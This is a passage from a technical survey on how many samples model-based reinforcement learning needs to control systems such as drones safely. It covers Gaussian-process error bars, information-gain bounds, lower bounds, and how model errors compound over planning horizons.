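An exploring agent can plan a path to states it knows little about. *Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003) analyses an algorithm that treats a state-action pair as known once it has enough samples from nearby. The agent then plans with a model of the known region. If a near-optimal policy stays inside that region, the agent can use that policy. Otherwise, some policy must have a reasonable chance of leaving the region, and the agent follows it to collect new data.

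Every successful trip adds a sample to a neighbourhood that needed one, so the number of trips depends on the number of neighbourhoods, not the number of states, which may be infinite. The planar drone has 10⁸ neighbourhoods of width 0.1, though the agent can skip those that no policy reaches, which may be most of them. Planned exploration gets the agent to the right states, but a learner that treats each neighbourhood separately still has to sample all the reachable ones.

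*Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) uses disagreement between models instead of distance. The agent keeps all the models that fit its data so far and looks for a policy under which they predict different states. Running that policy rules some of them out. Once the remaining models agree about everything the agent can reach, it can plan with any of them. If the true model is among the candidates and the agent can plan perfectly, the number of samples needed is polynomial in a measure of the problem's structure rather than in the number of states.

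Exploring by ruling out candidate models can take advantage of known structure in the dynamics. If the candidate models of a drone differ only in a few physical constants, a few energetic manoeuvres eliminate nearly all the wrong ones. If the candidates include the whole Lipschitz class, the agent must still visit cells throughout the state space.

*The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound that shows the effect of the model class directly. The algorithm scores each candidate model by its squared one-step prediction errors so far. Every few steps it picks a model at random, with much higher probability for models with low errors, and follows the policy that suits that model. It also adds random noise to every action. The regret over N steps is at most of order

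Nε² + ln m(ε)/ε²

where m(ε) is the packing number, the largest number of candidate models that are all at least ε apart. Its logarithm is essentially the metric entropy. The full paper multiplies the right-hand term by the number of action variables.

The term Nε² comes from using a model that is off by ε, which adds about ε² per step. The other term comes from finding that model, and it has the same form as the sample count from metric entropy. A smaller ε reduces the first term but increases the second, so the learner should choose ε to balance them.

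For Lipschitz dynamics with L = 1, ln m(ε) is about ε^−d. The two terms are then equal when ε = N^(−1/(d+4)), and the average regret per step is

N^(−2/(d+4))

With all constants set to 1, reducing the average extra loss per step to 0.1 takes 10⁶ steps for the planar drone, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10¹². For the full drone, it takes 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ steps. An average extra loss of 0.01 corresponds to a model error of 0.1, which takes 10¹⁰ samples to reach for the planar drone. The agent needs a hundred times as many steps because it may perform badly while learning and must then run long enough for those early losses to average out.

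These figures are upper bounds that assume persistent excitation. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues use a similar condition, which requires each wrong model's predictions to differ from the true model's by at least some minimum amount on average over any block of steps. A little noise on the actions can achieve this for a short list of quite different models. The assumption is demanding for the Lipschitz class, where a wrong model may differ from the true one in only one cell out of 10⁸. Noise on the actions would have to carry the drone into every such cell regularly, including those where it hits the floor. The bounds therefore mostly leave out the difficulty of reaching rare states, and an agent that must avoid some of those states can't meet the assumption by adding more noise.

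## How do Gaussian-process models depend on dimension?

An agent that must avoid some states needs to know where its model is unreliable before it goes there. A Gaussian-process model gives an error bar with every prediction, even at inputs far from any data. Most proofs that an agent can learn its dynamics safely therefore use these models. The method in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) accepts a plan only if it is safe for every transition function inside the error bars. The method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checks only a finite sample of these functions. How quickly the error bars shrink depends on the input dimension and on what the engineer assumes about the dynamics.

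### The prediction and its error bar

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as a random draw in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The kernel k(z, z′) states how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related, where z lists the state and action variables together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²))

where the lengthscale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the output stays similar.

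Suppose we have N samples and want to predict one variable of the next state. Let y be the list of its recorded values, K the N × N matrix of kernel values between the sampled inputs, k(z) the list of kernel values between z and those inputs, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The prediction μ_N and its variance σ_N² are

μ_N(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

σ_N²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

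The prediction is a weighted sum of the recorded values. Before any data, its variance is k(z, z), and nearby samples reduce it. With one sample and with ℓ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the standard deviation σ_N is 0.1 at the sampled input, 0.48 at distance 0.5 and almost 1 at distance 3. The Gaussian process can also learn only the correction to a physics model.

The real dynamics are not a random draw, so a guarantee needs a wider error bar. Prajapat and colleagues use a theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori which implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

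|f(z) − μ_N(z)| ≤ √β_N · σ_N(z)

for every input, every N and every state variable at once. Here β_N is a confidence factor and has nothing to do with the smoothness order β. Its value is given by

√β_N = B + √( ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(n_x/δ) )

The number of state variables has little direct effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. B contains the assumption about the dynamics, and the input dimension has its effect through the determinant.

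### What a bounded norm assumes

Each kernel k defines a space of functions that consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at points cᵢ, f(z) = Σ aᵢ k(cᵢ, z), and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is Σ aᵢaⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ). The theorem assumes that f is in this space and that its norm is at most a known number B.

The norm limits how large f can be and how fast it can change. If k(z, z) = 1, then |f| never exceeds B. For the squared-exponential kernel, f also has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ.

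A bounded norm is a much stronger assumption than a Lipschitz constant, though. Functions in the squared-exponential space are analytic, so one that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. The space therefore excludes the tent-shaped bumps used to prove the exponential bound for Lipschitz functions, whatever the value of B. It also excludes the force that the floor exerts on a drone, which is zero until they touch.

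Matérn kernels are less restrictive. The space of a Matérn kernel with parameter ν contains functions with roughly ν derivatives, including bumps confined to one cell. As ν grows, a suitably scaled Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel.

### Information gain

The information gain γ_N is the most that N measurements can reveal about f:

γ_N = max ½ ln det(I + K/σ²)

where the maximum is over all choices of N inputs. Two extreme cases show what it measures. If 1,000 inputs are so far apart that their outputs are unrelated, K is the identity matrix, and with σ = 1 the measurements provide 347 units of information. If all 1,000 measurements are at the same input, they provide only 3.5, because each one mostly repeats the others. A class of functions is easy to learn if γ_N grows slowly, since a few measurements then reveal most of what there is to know.

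Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, proved how fast γ_N grows for a fixed number of inputs d, with upper and lower bounds that match up to constant factors:

- squared-exponential kernel: (log N)^(d+1) / (log log N)^d
- Matérn kernel: N^(d/(2ν+d))

The proof of the upper bounds approximates the kernel with about M^d simple components, which leaves a remainder of at most e_M². N samples can then resolve at most about M^d + N·e_M²/σ² independent quantities, where the second term covers the remainder. For the Matérn kernel, the components come from a grid with about M points along each side of the unit cube. A function of norm 1 that is zero at every grid point can't exceed e_M anywhere else, and e_M shrinks as M^(−ν). The two terms balance when M is about N^(1/(2ν+d)), which gives the rate above. For the squared-exponential kernel, the components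 are polynomials of degree less than M in each variable. They fit this smoother kernel so well that e_M shrinks faster than exponentially, and M only has to be about log N / log log N, which is much smaller than for the Matérn kernel. Each resolved quantity can then provide about log N units of information, hence the extra factor of log N.

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) proved an upper bound of (log N)^(d+1) for the squared-exponential kernel. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) derived tighter bounds from the kernel's eigenvalues, but Janz and colleagues know of no proof that the 2020 paper's assumption about the eigenfunctions holds for either kernel.

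For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, a million samples and constants set to 1, γ_N is about 4,900 for the planar drone's eight inputs and 37,000 for the full drone's sixteen. The squared-exponential formula gives 8 million for eight inputs, but with σ = 1, γ_N can't exceed about 350,000 for a million samples. With the same constants, the formula falls below the corresponding limit for N samples only when N exceeds about 10⁸ for the planar drone and 10¹⁹ for the full drone, so the slower growth for very smooth functions matters only for enormous data sets.

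A kernel can also encode known structure. If f is a weighted sum of p known features, γ_N is at most (p/2) ln(1 + N/(pσ²)), regardless of the input dimension. For a drone with three unknown constants, γ_N is at most about 19 after a million samples.

### From information gain to a sample count

Suppose an agent only takes measurements where the full width of the error bar, 2√β_N σ_N(z), is at least ε. At such an input σ_N² is at least ε²/(4β_N), and a measurement there provides ½ ln(1 + σ_N²/σ²) units of information. If k(z, z) is at most 1, this is at least ε² ln(1 + 1/σ²) / (8β_N). All the measurements together can't provide more than γ_N, so their number satisfies

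N ≤ 8 β_N γ_N / (ε² ln(1 + 1/σ²))

After that many measurements, the error bar is at most ε at every input the agent can still choose, so the bound guarantees uniform accuracy over the region the agent can reach. Prajapat and colleagues prove a version of this bound for an agent that collects several measurements per trajectory.

Since β_N and γ_N both grow with N, the formula limits N only if their product grows more slowly than N. For three unknown parameters, with σ = B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it gives about 1.4 million samples for one state variable. The usual estimate is a few hundred, so the bound is very loose even in this easy case.

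For larger classes, β_N is roughly 2γ_N, and N is of order γ_N²/ε². With a squared-exponential kernel this gives ε^−2 (log 1/ε)^(2d), ignoring a few factors whose exponents don't depend on d. With a Matérn kernel, γ_N² grows more slowly than N only if ν is greater than d/2, which is 4 for the planar drone and 8 for the full drone. For the common choice ν = 2.5, the argument gives no finite sample count for either drone. Vignola and colleagues require γ_N³ to grow more slowly than N, which raises the thresholds to 8 and 16.

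The difficulty comes from the width of the error bars. Janz and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Lattimore that the width must in general depend on the information gain when the learner chooses each input based on earlier data. Some algorithms for finding the maximum of an unknown function avoid this problem by planning measurements in batches, and need only about γ_N/ε² samples. For Matérn kernels this is ε^−(2+d/ν) up to logarithmic factors, which is finite for every ν. But these algorithms require that f can be measured at any input, which isn't possible with a drone in flight.

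### Lower bounds from hidden peaks

*Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) proves a lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs in the bandit problem, where a learner chooses inputs, sees noisy values of f and must find an input whose value is within ε of the maximum. The proof divides the unit cube into M cells and places a peak of height 2ε in one of them, without the learner knowing which. As with the bumps in a Lipschitz function, the learner has to search every cell, so it needs on the order of M·σ²/ε² samples.

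The norm bound determines how narrow the peak can be, and therefore the number of cells, M. For a Matérn kernel, the width can shrink as (ε/B)^(1/ν), so M is about (B/ε)^(d/ν). This is the general smoothness rate with ν in place of β. For the squared-exponential kernel, a peak confined to one cell would have infinite norm. Scarlett and colleagues therefore use a peak with small tails that spread over the whole cube, and show that the tails' combined effect is too small to help the learner. The peak's width shrinks only as 1/√log(B/ε), so M is about (log(B/ε))^(d/2).

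Prajapat and colleagues carry these results over to learning dynamics. For an agent that must find a near-optimal policy, they state that N must be at least of order

- (σ²/ε²) · (log(B/ε))^(n_x/2) for the squared-exponential kernel
- (σ²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(n_x/ν) for the Matérn kernel

Their proof uses a system whose next state depends only on the action, x' = f(u) + w, and whose reward is the state itself. The best action maximises f, so an algorithm that needed fewer samples would also solve the bandit problem faster than is possible. These algorithms assume bounded noise, whereas Scarlett and colleagues assume Gaussian noise. The difference hardly matters, because N Gaussian noise values all stay below σ√(2 ln(N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

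The proof does not quite support the exponent in the theorem. In the bandit bound, d is the number of inputs to f, and in this system the only inputs are the actions. The appendix proves the bound with d in the exponent, but the theorem has n_x there, and no step connects the two. For m action variables, the proof gives an exponent of m/2, which equals n_x/2 only if there are as many action variables as state variables. For the planar drone, the proof gives an exponent of 1 instead of 3.

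The bandit result gives a strong lower bound for learning a uniformly accurate model. If a model is within ε/2 of f everywhere, the value of f at the input that maximises the model is within ε of the maximum of f. Learning such a model is therefore at least as hard as the bandit problem with all d inputs, so the exponent for the squared-exponential kernel is at least d/2, which is larger than n_x/2.

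### How large a logarithmic factor can be

Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm, SageDynX, has an upper bound with exponent 2n_x for the squared-exponential kernel. However, the kernel takes actions as well as states, so the growth of γ_N suggests an exponent of 2d. They describe the upper and lower bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. The table shows the size of these factors for B/ε = 100, leaving out σ²/ε², where n is the dimension in the exponent, whether n_x or d.

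| n | Squared-exponential, lower bound (exponent n/2) | Squared-exponential, upper bound (exponent 2n) | Matérn with ν = 2.5, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 2 × 10⁵ | 1,600 |
| 8 | 450 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 12 | 9,500 | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ |
| 16 | 2 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10¹² |

The lower and upper bounds for the squared-exponential kernel both grow exponentially with the dimension n. Each added dimension multiplies the lower bound by 2.1 and the upper bound by 21, and at twelve dimensions the two bounds differ by a factor of about 10¹².

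*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* states that the smoothness of the squared-exponential kernel "effectively combats the curse of dimensionality". This is right if d stays fixed while ε shrinks. In twelve dimensions, for example, making ε ten times smaller multiplies the logarithmic factor in the squared-exponential lower bound by only 11, but multiplies the corresponding Matérn factor by about 60,000. The claim is misleading if ε stays fixed while d grows.

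The table shows only how the bounds scale. Scarlett and colleagues treat d as a constant and assume that ε/B is small enough, and the constants omitted from their bounds can depend exponentially on d.

Recent work has settled much of the gap for the bandit problem. Iwazaki (2026), in *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel*, proves that on the surface of a sphere, any algorithm needs at least of order

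ε^−2 · (log(1/ε) / log log(1/ε))^d

samples. The exponent is now d instead of d/2, which matches the best upper bound apart from the double logarithm and factors that don't depend on d. For d = 12 and ε = 0.01, the factor after ε^−2 is about 600,000, compared with 9,500 from the older bound. The proof replaces the hidden peak with functions built from spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves.

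Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, extend the result to the cube and to almost any kernel. They show that, in the worst case, a learner's total loss over N steps is at least of order √(N·γ_N / log N) more than if it had always chosen the best input. For the six common kernels they examine, the best algorithms achieve √(N·γ_N) up to a factor of at most √log N. The proof constructs a hard function for each direction in function space that N noisy samples can barely resolve, so it doesn't depend on the shape of a particular kernel. The bound applies to the loss during learning and doesn't directly bound the samples needed for an accurate final model, but it does mean that γ_N measures a real difficulty and isn't just a by-product of one method of proof.

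### Choosing the kernel and the norm bound

An engineer chooses B and the kernel, and so can respond to these numbers by choosing a smaller class. A smoother kernel or a smaller B gives narrower error bars from the same data. Some such choice is unavoidable because, as Vignola and colleagues point out, no one can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics. With a good simulator, B only has to bound the difference between the simulator and the real robot, which may be small.

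However, the guarantee holds only if the real dynamics belong to the chosen class. For example, Shi and colleagues' landing data have a gap between −2 and −1 m/s. Suppose there is one sample at each edge of the gap, with noise σ = 0.1. In the middle, a squared-exponential kernel gives a standard deviation of 0.19 with a lengthscale of 1 m/s and 0.98 with a lengthscale of 0.25 m/s. If the airflow really changes on a scale of 0.25 m/s, the longer lengthscale makes the error bar about five times too narrow, and a planner could treat a dangerous descent as safe.

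The measurements y don't correct this mistake, because the formula for σ_N² contains only the sampled inputs, not y. A measurement far outside its predicted range changes the prediction but not the width of the error bars, unless the engineer also revises the kernel or B.

Engineers often fit the kernel to data. In a pendulum experiment, Prajapat and colleagues choose the kernel's parameters by maximum likelihood, picking the values that make the recorded data most probable. Their theorem assumes that the kernel and B are correct from the start, so it doesn't cover errors in this step. The pendulum model has three inputs, and its initial data are 27 points on a 3 × 3 × 3 grid. A grid with three points per input would have 6,561 points for the planar drone and 43 million for the full drone.

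We can prove from data that B is too small, but not that it is large enough. If two noise-free values half a lengthscale apart differ by 1, the norm of f under a squared-exponential kernel must be at least 2.06, so any smaller B is too small. But a narrow peak between the samples could make the norm far larger without changing any recorded value.

An engineer who is unsure can cautiously assume a larger B or a shorter lengthscale ℓ, but the lower bounds show that either choice requires more samples. With twelve inputs and B/ε = 100, doubling B multiplies the required samples by 2.3 for the squared-exponential kernel and by 28 for the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5. Halving ℓ has a much larger effect, multiplying the required samples by about 4,000 for both kernels, because the number of cells in Scarlett and colleagues' construction grows as (1/ℓ)^d.

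A large B can also make planning harder. Vignola and colleagues check each plan against functions drawn at random from the Gaussian process, and their proof holds only if at least one of these functions is close to the true dynamics. The number of draws that guarantees this grows at least as fast as exp(n_x·B²/2). For B = 2 and δ = 0.01, it is at least 750,000 for six state variables and 10¹¹ for twelve. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer draws are enough in practice, though without the formal guarantee.

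## How accurate must a model be to keep a system safe?

The error bars and sample counts so far are all for a single prediction step. A controller that checks a plan for safety has to predict many steps ahead, usually by feeding each predicted state back into the model to get the next one. Errors can grow with each step, so the one-step error ε may have to be far smaller than the final error the controller can tolerate. How much smaller depends on the length of the plan and how strongly the system amplifies errors.

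### How errors grow along a plan

Suppose the model and the real system start in the same state and receive the same actions. Let e_k be the distance between the predicted state x̂ and the true state x after k steps. At the next step, the model adds a new error of at most ε, and the dynamics stretch the existing gap by a factor of at most L:

e_(k+1) ≤ ‖f̂(x̂, u) − f(x̂, u)‖ + ‖f(x̂, u) − f(x, u)‖ ≤ ε + L·e_k

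Here f̂ is the model, and L is the Lipschitz constant of f in the state alone, with the action held fixed. Since e_0 = 0, applying this H times gives

e_H ≤ ε · (1 + L + … + L^(H−1))

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound in this form for systems without noise. Asadi and colleagues proved a version for random systems, with Wasserstein distance as the measure of error. The sum behaves differently in three cases:

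- If L is below 1, old errors fade, and the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − L). For L = 0.9 the limit is 10, however long the plan.
- If L equals 1, errors neither fade nor grow, and the sum is H.
- If L is above 1, old errors grow exponentially. A one-metre pendulum balanced upright, with a time step of 0.03 seconds, has a growth factor of about 1.1. The sum is then 57 after 20 steps and about 1,160 after 50.

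Some systems reach the bound exactly. If the true system is x' = 1.1x and the model is x' = 1.1x + ε, every new error has the same sign and the dynamics amplify it by the full factor of 1.1 at each step. For other systems the bound is pessimistic, because it assumes that the error points in the direction of greatest growth at every step. A drone's position and velocity, updated every 0.02 seconds, have L ≈ 1.01, so the bound allows for 148-fold growth of an initial error in ten seconds, but a velocity error of 0.1 m/s shifts the position by only 1 m in that time, a factor of ten.

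The derivation assumes the model is accurate at the predicted states, which the real system may never visit. Asadi and colleagues show that the model's own Lipschitz constant can replace that of the true system. The model then only has to be accurate along the true path, where data are easier to collect. An engineer can also limit the model's Lipschitz constant during training, which isn't possible for the real dynamics.

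### From a safety margin to a sample count

Suppose a planned path stays at least 0.5 away from every unsafe state, in units where each input runs from 0 to 1. The real path is safe if the prediction error stays below 0.5 throughout. With H = 20 and L = 1.1, a one-step error of ε can grow to about 57ε, so ε must be below about 0.009. For Lipschitz dynamics with four inputs and all constants in the sample bound set to 1, the number of samples needed is N = ε^−6, or about 2 × 10¹². With L = 0.9, N is about 3 × 10⁷.

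The table gives the same calculation for the planar drone's eight inputs and for a system with three unknown constants, where N is about 3/ε².

| L | Sum for H = 20 | Largest ε | N, Lipschitz, d = 4 | N, Lipschitz, d = 8 | N, three unknown constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 0.057 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹² | 900 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.025 | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁶ | 5,000 |
| 1.1 | 57 | 0.009 | 2 × 10¹² | 4 × 10²⁰ | 40,000 |

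At 50 samples a second, collecting 3 × 10⁷ samples takes a week and collecting 2 × 10¹² takes about 1,400 years. The smaller number is enough if the system damps errors by 10% per step, while the larger is needed if it amplifies them by 10%, with everything else equal. For a model with three unknown constants, going from damping to amplification raises the required number of samples N only about 40-fold, because N scales as ε⁻² instead of ε⁻⁶ or ε⁻¹⁰.

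Longer plans also increase N. For L = 1.1, planning 21 steps ahead instead of 20 almost doubles N with four inputs and triples it with eight.

### Horizon and dimension multiply

This calculation shows how much accuracy is enough, not how much is necessary. A cleverer method might avoid the amplification. Maran and colleagues prove that no method can avoid it for Lipschitz systems in general. To find a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best, every algorithm needs at least of order

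L^((H−2)d) · ε^−(2+d)

samples in the worst case, even if it can draw a next state from any state and action it likes. The horizon and the dimension multiply each other in the exponent of L. For L = 1.1, H = 20 and d = 4, the factor in front of ε^−(2+d) is about 960. With eight inputs it is about 900,000, and with four inputs and a horizon of 40 it is about 2 million.

The proof uses a system whose dynamics amplify a small early signal. State and action have d/2 variables each. The agent's first action becomes its second state, so by the second step it has chosen all d inputs of an unknown function. The function's value, at most L^−(H−2)/2, becomes the first variable of the next state. Every later step multiplies the state by L, and the reward is the first variable at the end. The agent is therefore searching for the maximum of a function whose Lipschitz constant is of order L^(H−2). As in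 the bump argument, the number of cells to search grows as the d-th power of this constant.

In this construction the agent knows the reward, and only the dynamics are unknown. The bound therefore covers a case that the comparison with stochastic optimisation did not, because there the reward was unknown.

### When noise removes the exponential growth

Some guarantees grow only polynomially with the horizon. They measure the model's error in total variation. In Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, the predicted total reward is off by at most

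ε_p · H(H − 1)/2

if each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the one-step distribution is within ε_p of the truth in total variation. A mistake at one step can spoil at most all the rewards that follow, and adding these up over the plan gives the factor H(H − 1)/2, which is 190 for H = 20. The Lipschitz constant doesn't appear.

Without noise, this bound is useless for even a slightly wrong model, because the total variation distance between two different deterministic predictions is always 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the predicted and true distributions overlap, and a small prediction error Δ gives a distance of about 0.4·Δ/σ.

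Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, build on this overlap. In their systems, the noise is Gaussian with the same σ in every state variable at every step. They prove a simulation lemma, a bound on how much a model can underestimate the cost of a policy:

true cost − predicted cost ≤ √(H·V) · √(E[Σ min(ε_h²/σ², 1)])

Here ε_h is the model's error at step h, the average is over the states the policy visits in the real system, and V is the mean square of the total cost. If each step costs at most 1 and the error never exceeds ε, the right-hand side is at most H²ε/σ.

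A simpler argument shows why L drops out. If a real drone and a simulated one start in the same state, we can pair their random outcomes so that they also land in the same state in all but a fraction 0.4·ε/σ of cases, because the two noise distributions overlap. When they land together, there is no error for the next step to amplify. The chance that they separate during an H-step plan is at most 0.4·Hε/σ, so the predicted probability of a crash is off by no more than this. To get that probability right to within 0.01 over 20 steps, ε must be about 0.00125σ. Going from 20 to 200 steps requires ε to be ten times smaller, whereas under the Lipschitz bound with L = 1.1 it would have to be 30 million times smaller.

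Maran and colleagues' hard system lacks this protection. Its noise occurs only at the second step and is scaled down along with the signal, and the later steps are deterministic. Noise of a fixed size would hide a signal of size L^−(H−2). The costs must also stay moderate, because V would grow exponentially if the cost were the amplified state. A crash probability meets this condition because it can't exceed 1.

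The lemma has two practical limits. First, a system with little noise needs a very accurate model. For σ = 0.001, the required accuracy of 0.00125σ is about a millionth. Second, the lemma shows only that the prediction can be trusted, not that the plan is safe. With L = 1.1, the real noise grows too, and after 20 steps the state has a standard deviation of 14.5σ. An accurate model predicts this spread correctly, which may show that the plan is dangerous.

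The number of samples still depends on the dimension when the system is noisy. If ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/H, the count for Lipschitz dynamics grows as H^(d+2). With four inputs, a plan ten times as long needs a million times as many samples. Kakade and colleagues avoid an exponent that grows with d by assuming that f is a weighted sum of known features. With p features, and with p + n_x at least H, their algorithm's total extra cost over T runs is of order √(p(p + n_x)H³T), up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon then requires eight times as many runs to reach the same average extra cost.

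### Planning favours the model's mistakes

An error bound that holds everywhere protects every plan, but a low average error may not protect the chosen one, because a planner tends to pick plans for which the model is too optimistic. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the errors in their predicted costs are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The true cost of the plan that looks best will, on average, be about 3.2 higher than predicted.

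A model's average error also depends on which states the planner sends the system through. The drone model that is wrong by 0.5 m/s near the floor has an average error of only 0.0005 m/s on its flight log. If a plan for a fast landing spends a fifth of its steps near the floor, the average error along that plan is 0.1 m/s, or 200 times as large.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect on published world models, which predict image features instead of physical states. One task is to move through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences near those, and repeats. Its plan solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final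 plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of those problems, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

Keeping the actions within the range of the training data reduced the losses from 52% to 37% on the door task, but left them at 16% on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In the cube task, the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. The predicted cost was almost useless for telling failing plans from successful ones.

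A check that uses other information worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions from consecutive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. Success on the door task rose from 39% to 76%.

Another remedy is to train the model on the states that planning leads to. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly corrects the planner's trajectories and adds them to the training data. This extends the region where the model is reliable, but collecting such data with a real drone would mean flying some plans that the model wrongly predicted to be safe.

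### One unknown error can make a model useless

A model can also fail by being too pessimistic. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, Jiang describes a robot that must find the only gate in a wall to reach a reward. Its model is correct everywhere except at the gate, where it has solid wall. The model therefore contains no route to the reward, so the robot has to try the wall piece by piece, colliding with it on each failed attempt.

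Jiang proves that even if a model is wrong at only one state and action, the number of real trajectories needed to find a near-optimal policy can still grow with the number of states, as it would without a model. This is because the agent doesn't know where the error is. Six state variables with ten values each give a million states, and a model that is right in all but one of them is no help in the worst case.

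The model becomes useful again if its errors are always optimistic, meaning that its best predicted reward stays at least as high as the best true reward, whichever errors the agent has corrected. The agent can then follow the model's best policy, record where outcomes differ from its predictions, and correct those entries. The number of trajectories needed grows with the square of the number of wrong entries and with H⁴/ε³, but not with the number of states.

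Optimism about uncertain states works better for finding rewards than for avoiding dangers. An agent that follows an optimistic model discovers a wall missing from that model by hitting it. If the agent assumes the worst about every uncertain state, it avoids the collision but may never find a gate that leads to a reward.

### Replanning and feedback

Most controllers carry out only the first action of a plan, measure the new state and plan again. The prediction error therefore starts from zero at every step, and a bad prediction for step 20 often does no harm because the controller corrects it long before then.

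Replanning helps only while a safe action remains. Suppose a drone descends at 4 m/s and its model predicts that it can brake at 5 m/s², which takes 1.6 m. If the drone can really brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 2 m. A controller that starts braking 1.7 m above the floor will detect the error within a few steps, but the motors are already at full thrust, so the drone will hit the floor. To prevent this, the model must predict the whole braking manoeuvre accurately before it begins.

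Feedback can reduce the growth factor. If x' = 1.1x + u and the controller applies u = −0.2x, the combined system is x' = 0.9x. The bound then holds with L = 0.9, provided the check simulates the feedback rule instead of a fixed list of actions. In the example with four inputs, this reduces N from 2 × 10¹² to 3 × 10⁷. If ε is at most 0.05, which requires about 6 × 10⁷ samples, a margin of 0.5 is then enough for a plan of any length.

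Choosing such a rule can require a much less accurate model than predicting the path does. For x' = a·x + u, the rule u = −1.1x makes errors shrink for every a between 0.1 and 2.1. But for some systems, such as the long chains with few actuators, finding a suitable rule can take exponentially many samples. Feedback also stops working when the motors reach their limits, as in the braking example.

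To show that L is below 1, an engineer has to analyse the dynamics and the policy together. Prajapat and colleagues use the general bound L ≤ L_f(1 + L_π), where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. This bound is never smaller than L_f, so it can't show that feedback damps errors, even when feedback does damp them.

### Predicting several steps at once

A model could also predict the state after h actions directly, without using its own intermediate predictions. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, train H separate functions, one for each number of steps. In their bound on the error in predicted total reward, the largest term grows as H − 1 instead of H(H − 1)/2, which is 19 instead of 190 for H = 20. On three simulated control tasks, their model consistently matched or beat the one-step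 model when used to estimate future rewards.

The gain depends on how hard the longer predictions are to learn. Each function takes the starting state and all h actions as inputs, so for the planar drone with h = 20 it has 46 inputs instead of 8. If the only assumption is Lipschitz continuity, the exponent of 1/ε rises from 10 to 48, and the multi-step model replaces the difficulty of a long horizon with that of a high input dimension. The 2019 analysis avoids this by assuming a class of functions whose complexity grows only slowly with h.

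Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, compare repeating a one-step model with using a direct model that predicts H steps ahead, for stable linear systems. If the measurements include the whole state, repeating the one-step model gives the smaller error once there is enough data. The direct model has more parameters to estimate, and one term of its error is H times as large. If the measurements include only part of the state, such as positions without velocities, and the model doesn't use earlier measurements, the direct model can be much better. In that case the one-step model has a systematic error that more data doesn't remove, and repeating the model compounds it.

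### Margins that follow the uncertainty

A single ε for the whole region makes the planner keep the same safety margin everywhere, even in states where the model has plenty of data. Prajapat and colleagues instead check each plan against every model inside the error bars, so their margin is narrower where the model has more data.

The timing of the uncertainty also matters. If L = 1.1 and a 20-step plan has a one-step error of at most 0.002 for the first 15 steps and 0.02 for the last five, the final error is at most 0.22, which is within a margin of 0.5. If the five uncertain steps come first, the dynamics have more time to amplify their errors, so the bound rises to 0.57 and the planner must reject the plan. Using 0.02 for all 20 steps would give a bound of 1.15 in both cases.

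Zhu and colleagues apply a similar idea to choosing actions. They prove that an arbitrarily small model error can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions, so no fixed level of accuracy is enough for every decision. Under their rule, the agent follows a reference policy unless another action's predicted advantage exceeds the combined error bounds. With H = 20, ε_p = 0.001 and exactly known rewards, the predicted advantage at the first step must exceed 0.38. If the error bounds hold, the resulting policy's expected reward is at least as high as the reference policy's, even when the agent replans at every step, but a particular run can still crash.

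A planner can also stop a prediction when the uncertainty gets too large. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) cuts off simulated trajectories at a fixed uncertainty threshold, which keeps the worst predictions out of the agent's training data. Stopping the prediction doesn't make a drone's flight beyond that point safe, so its controller also needs a backup manoeuvre that is safe from the last state it can predict reliably.

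## What does dimension cost an agent that must stay safe while learning?

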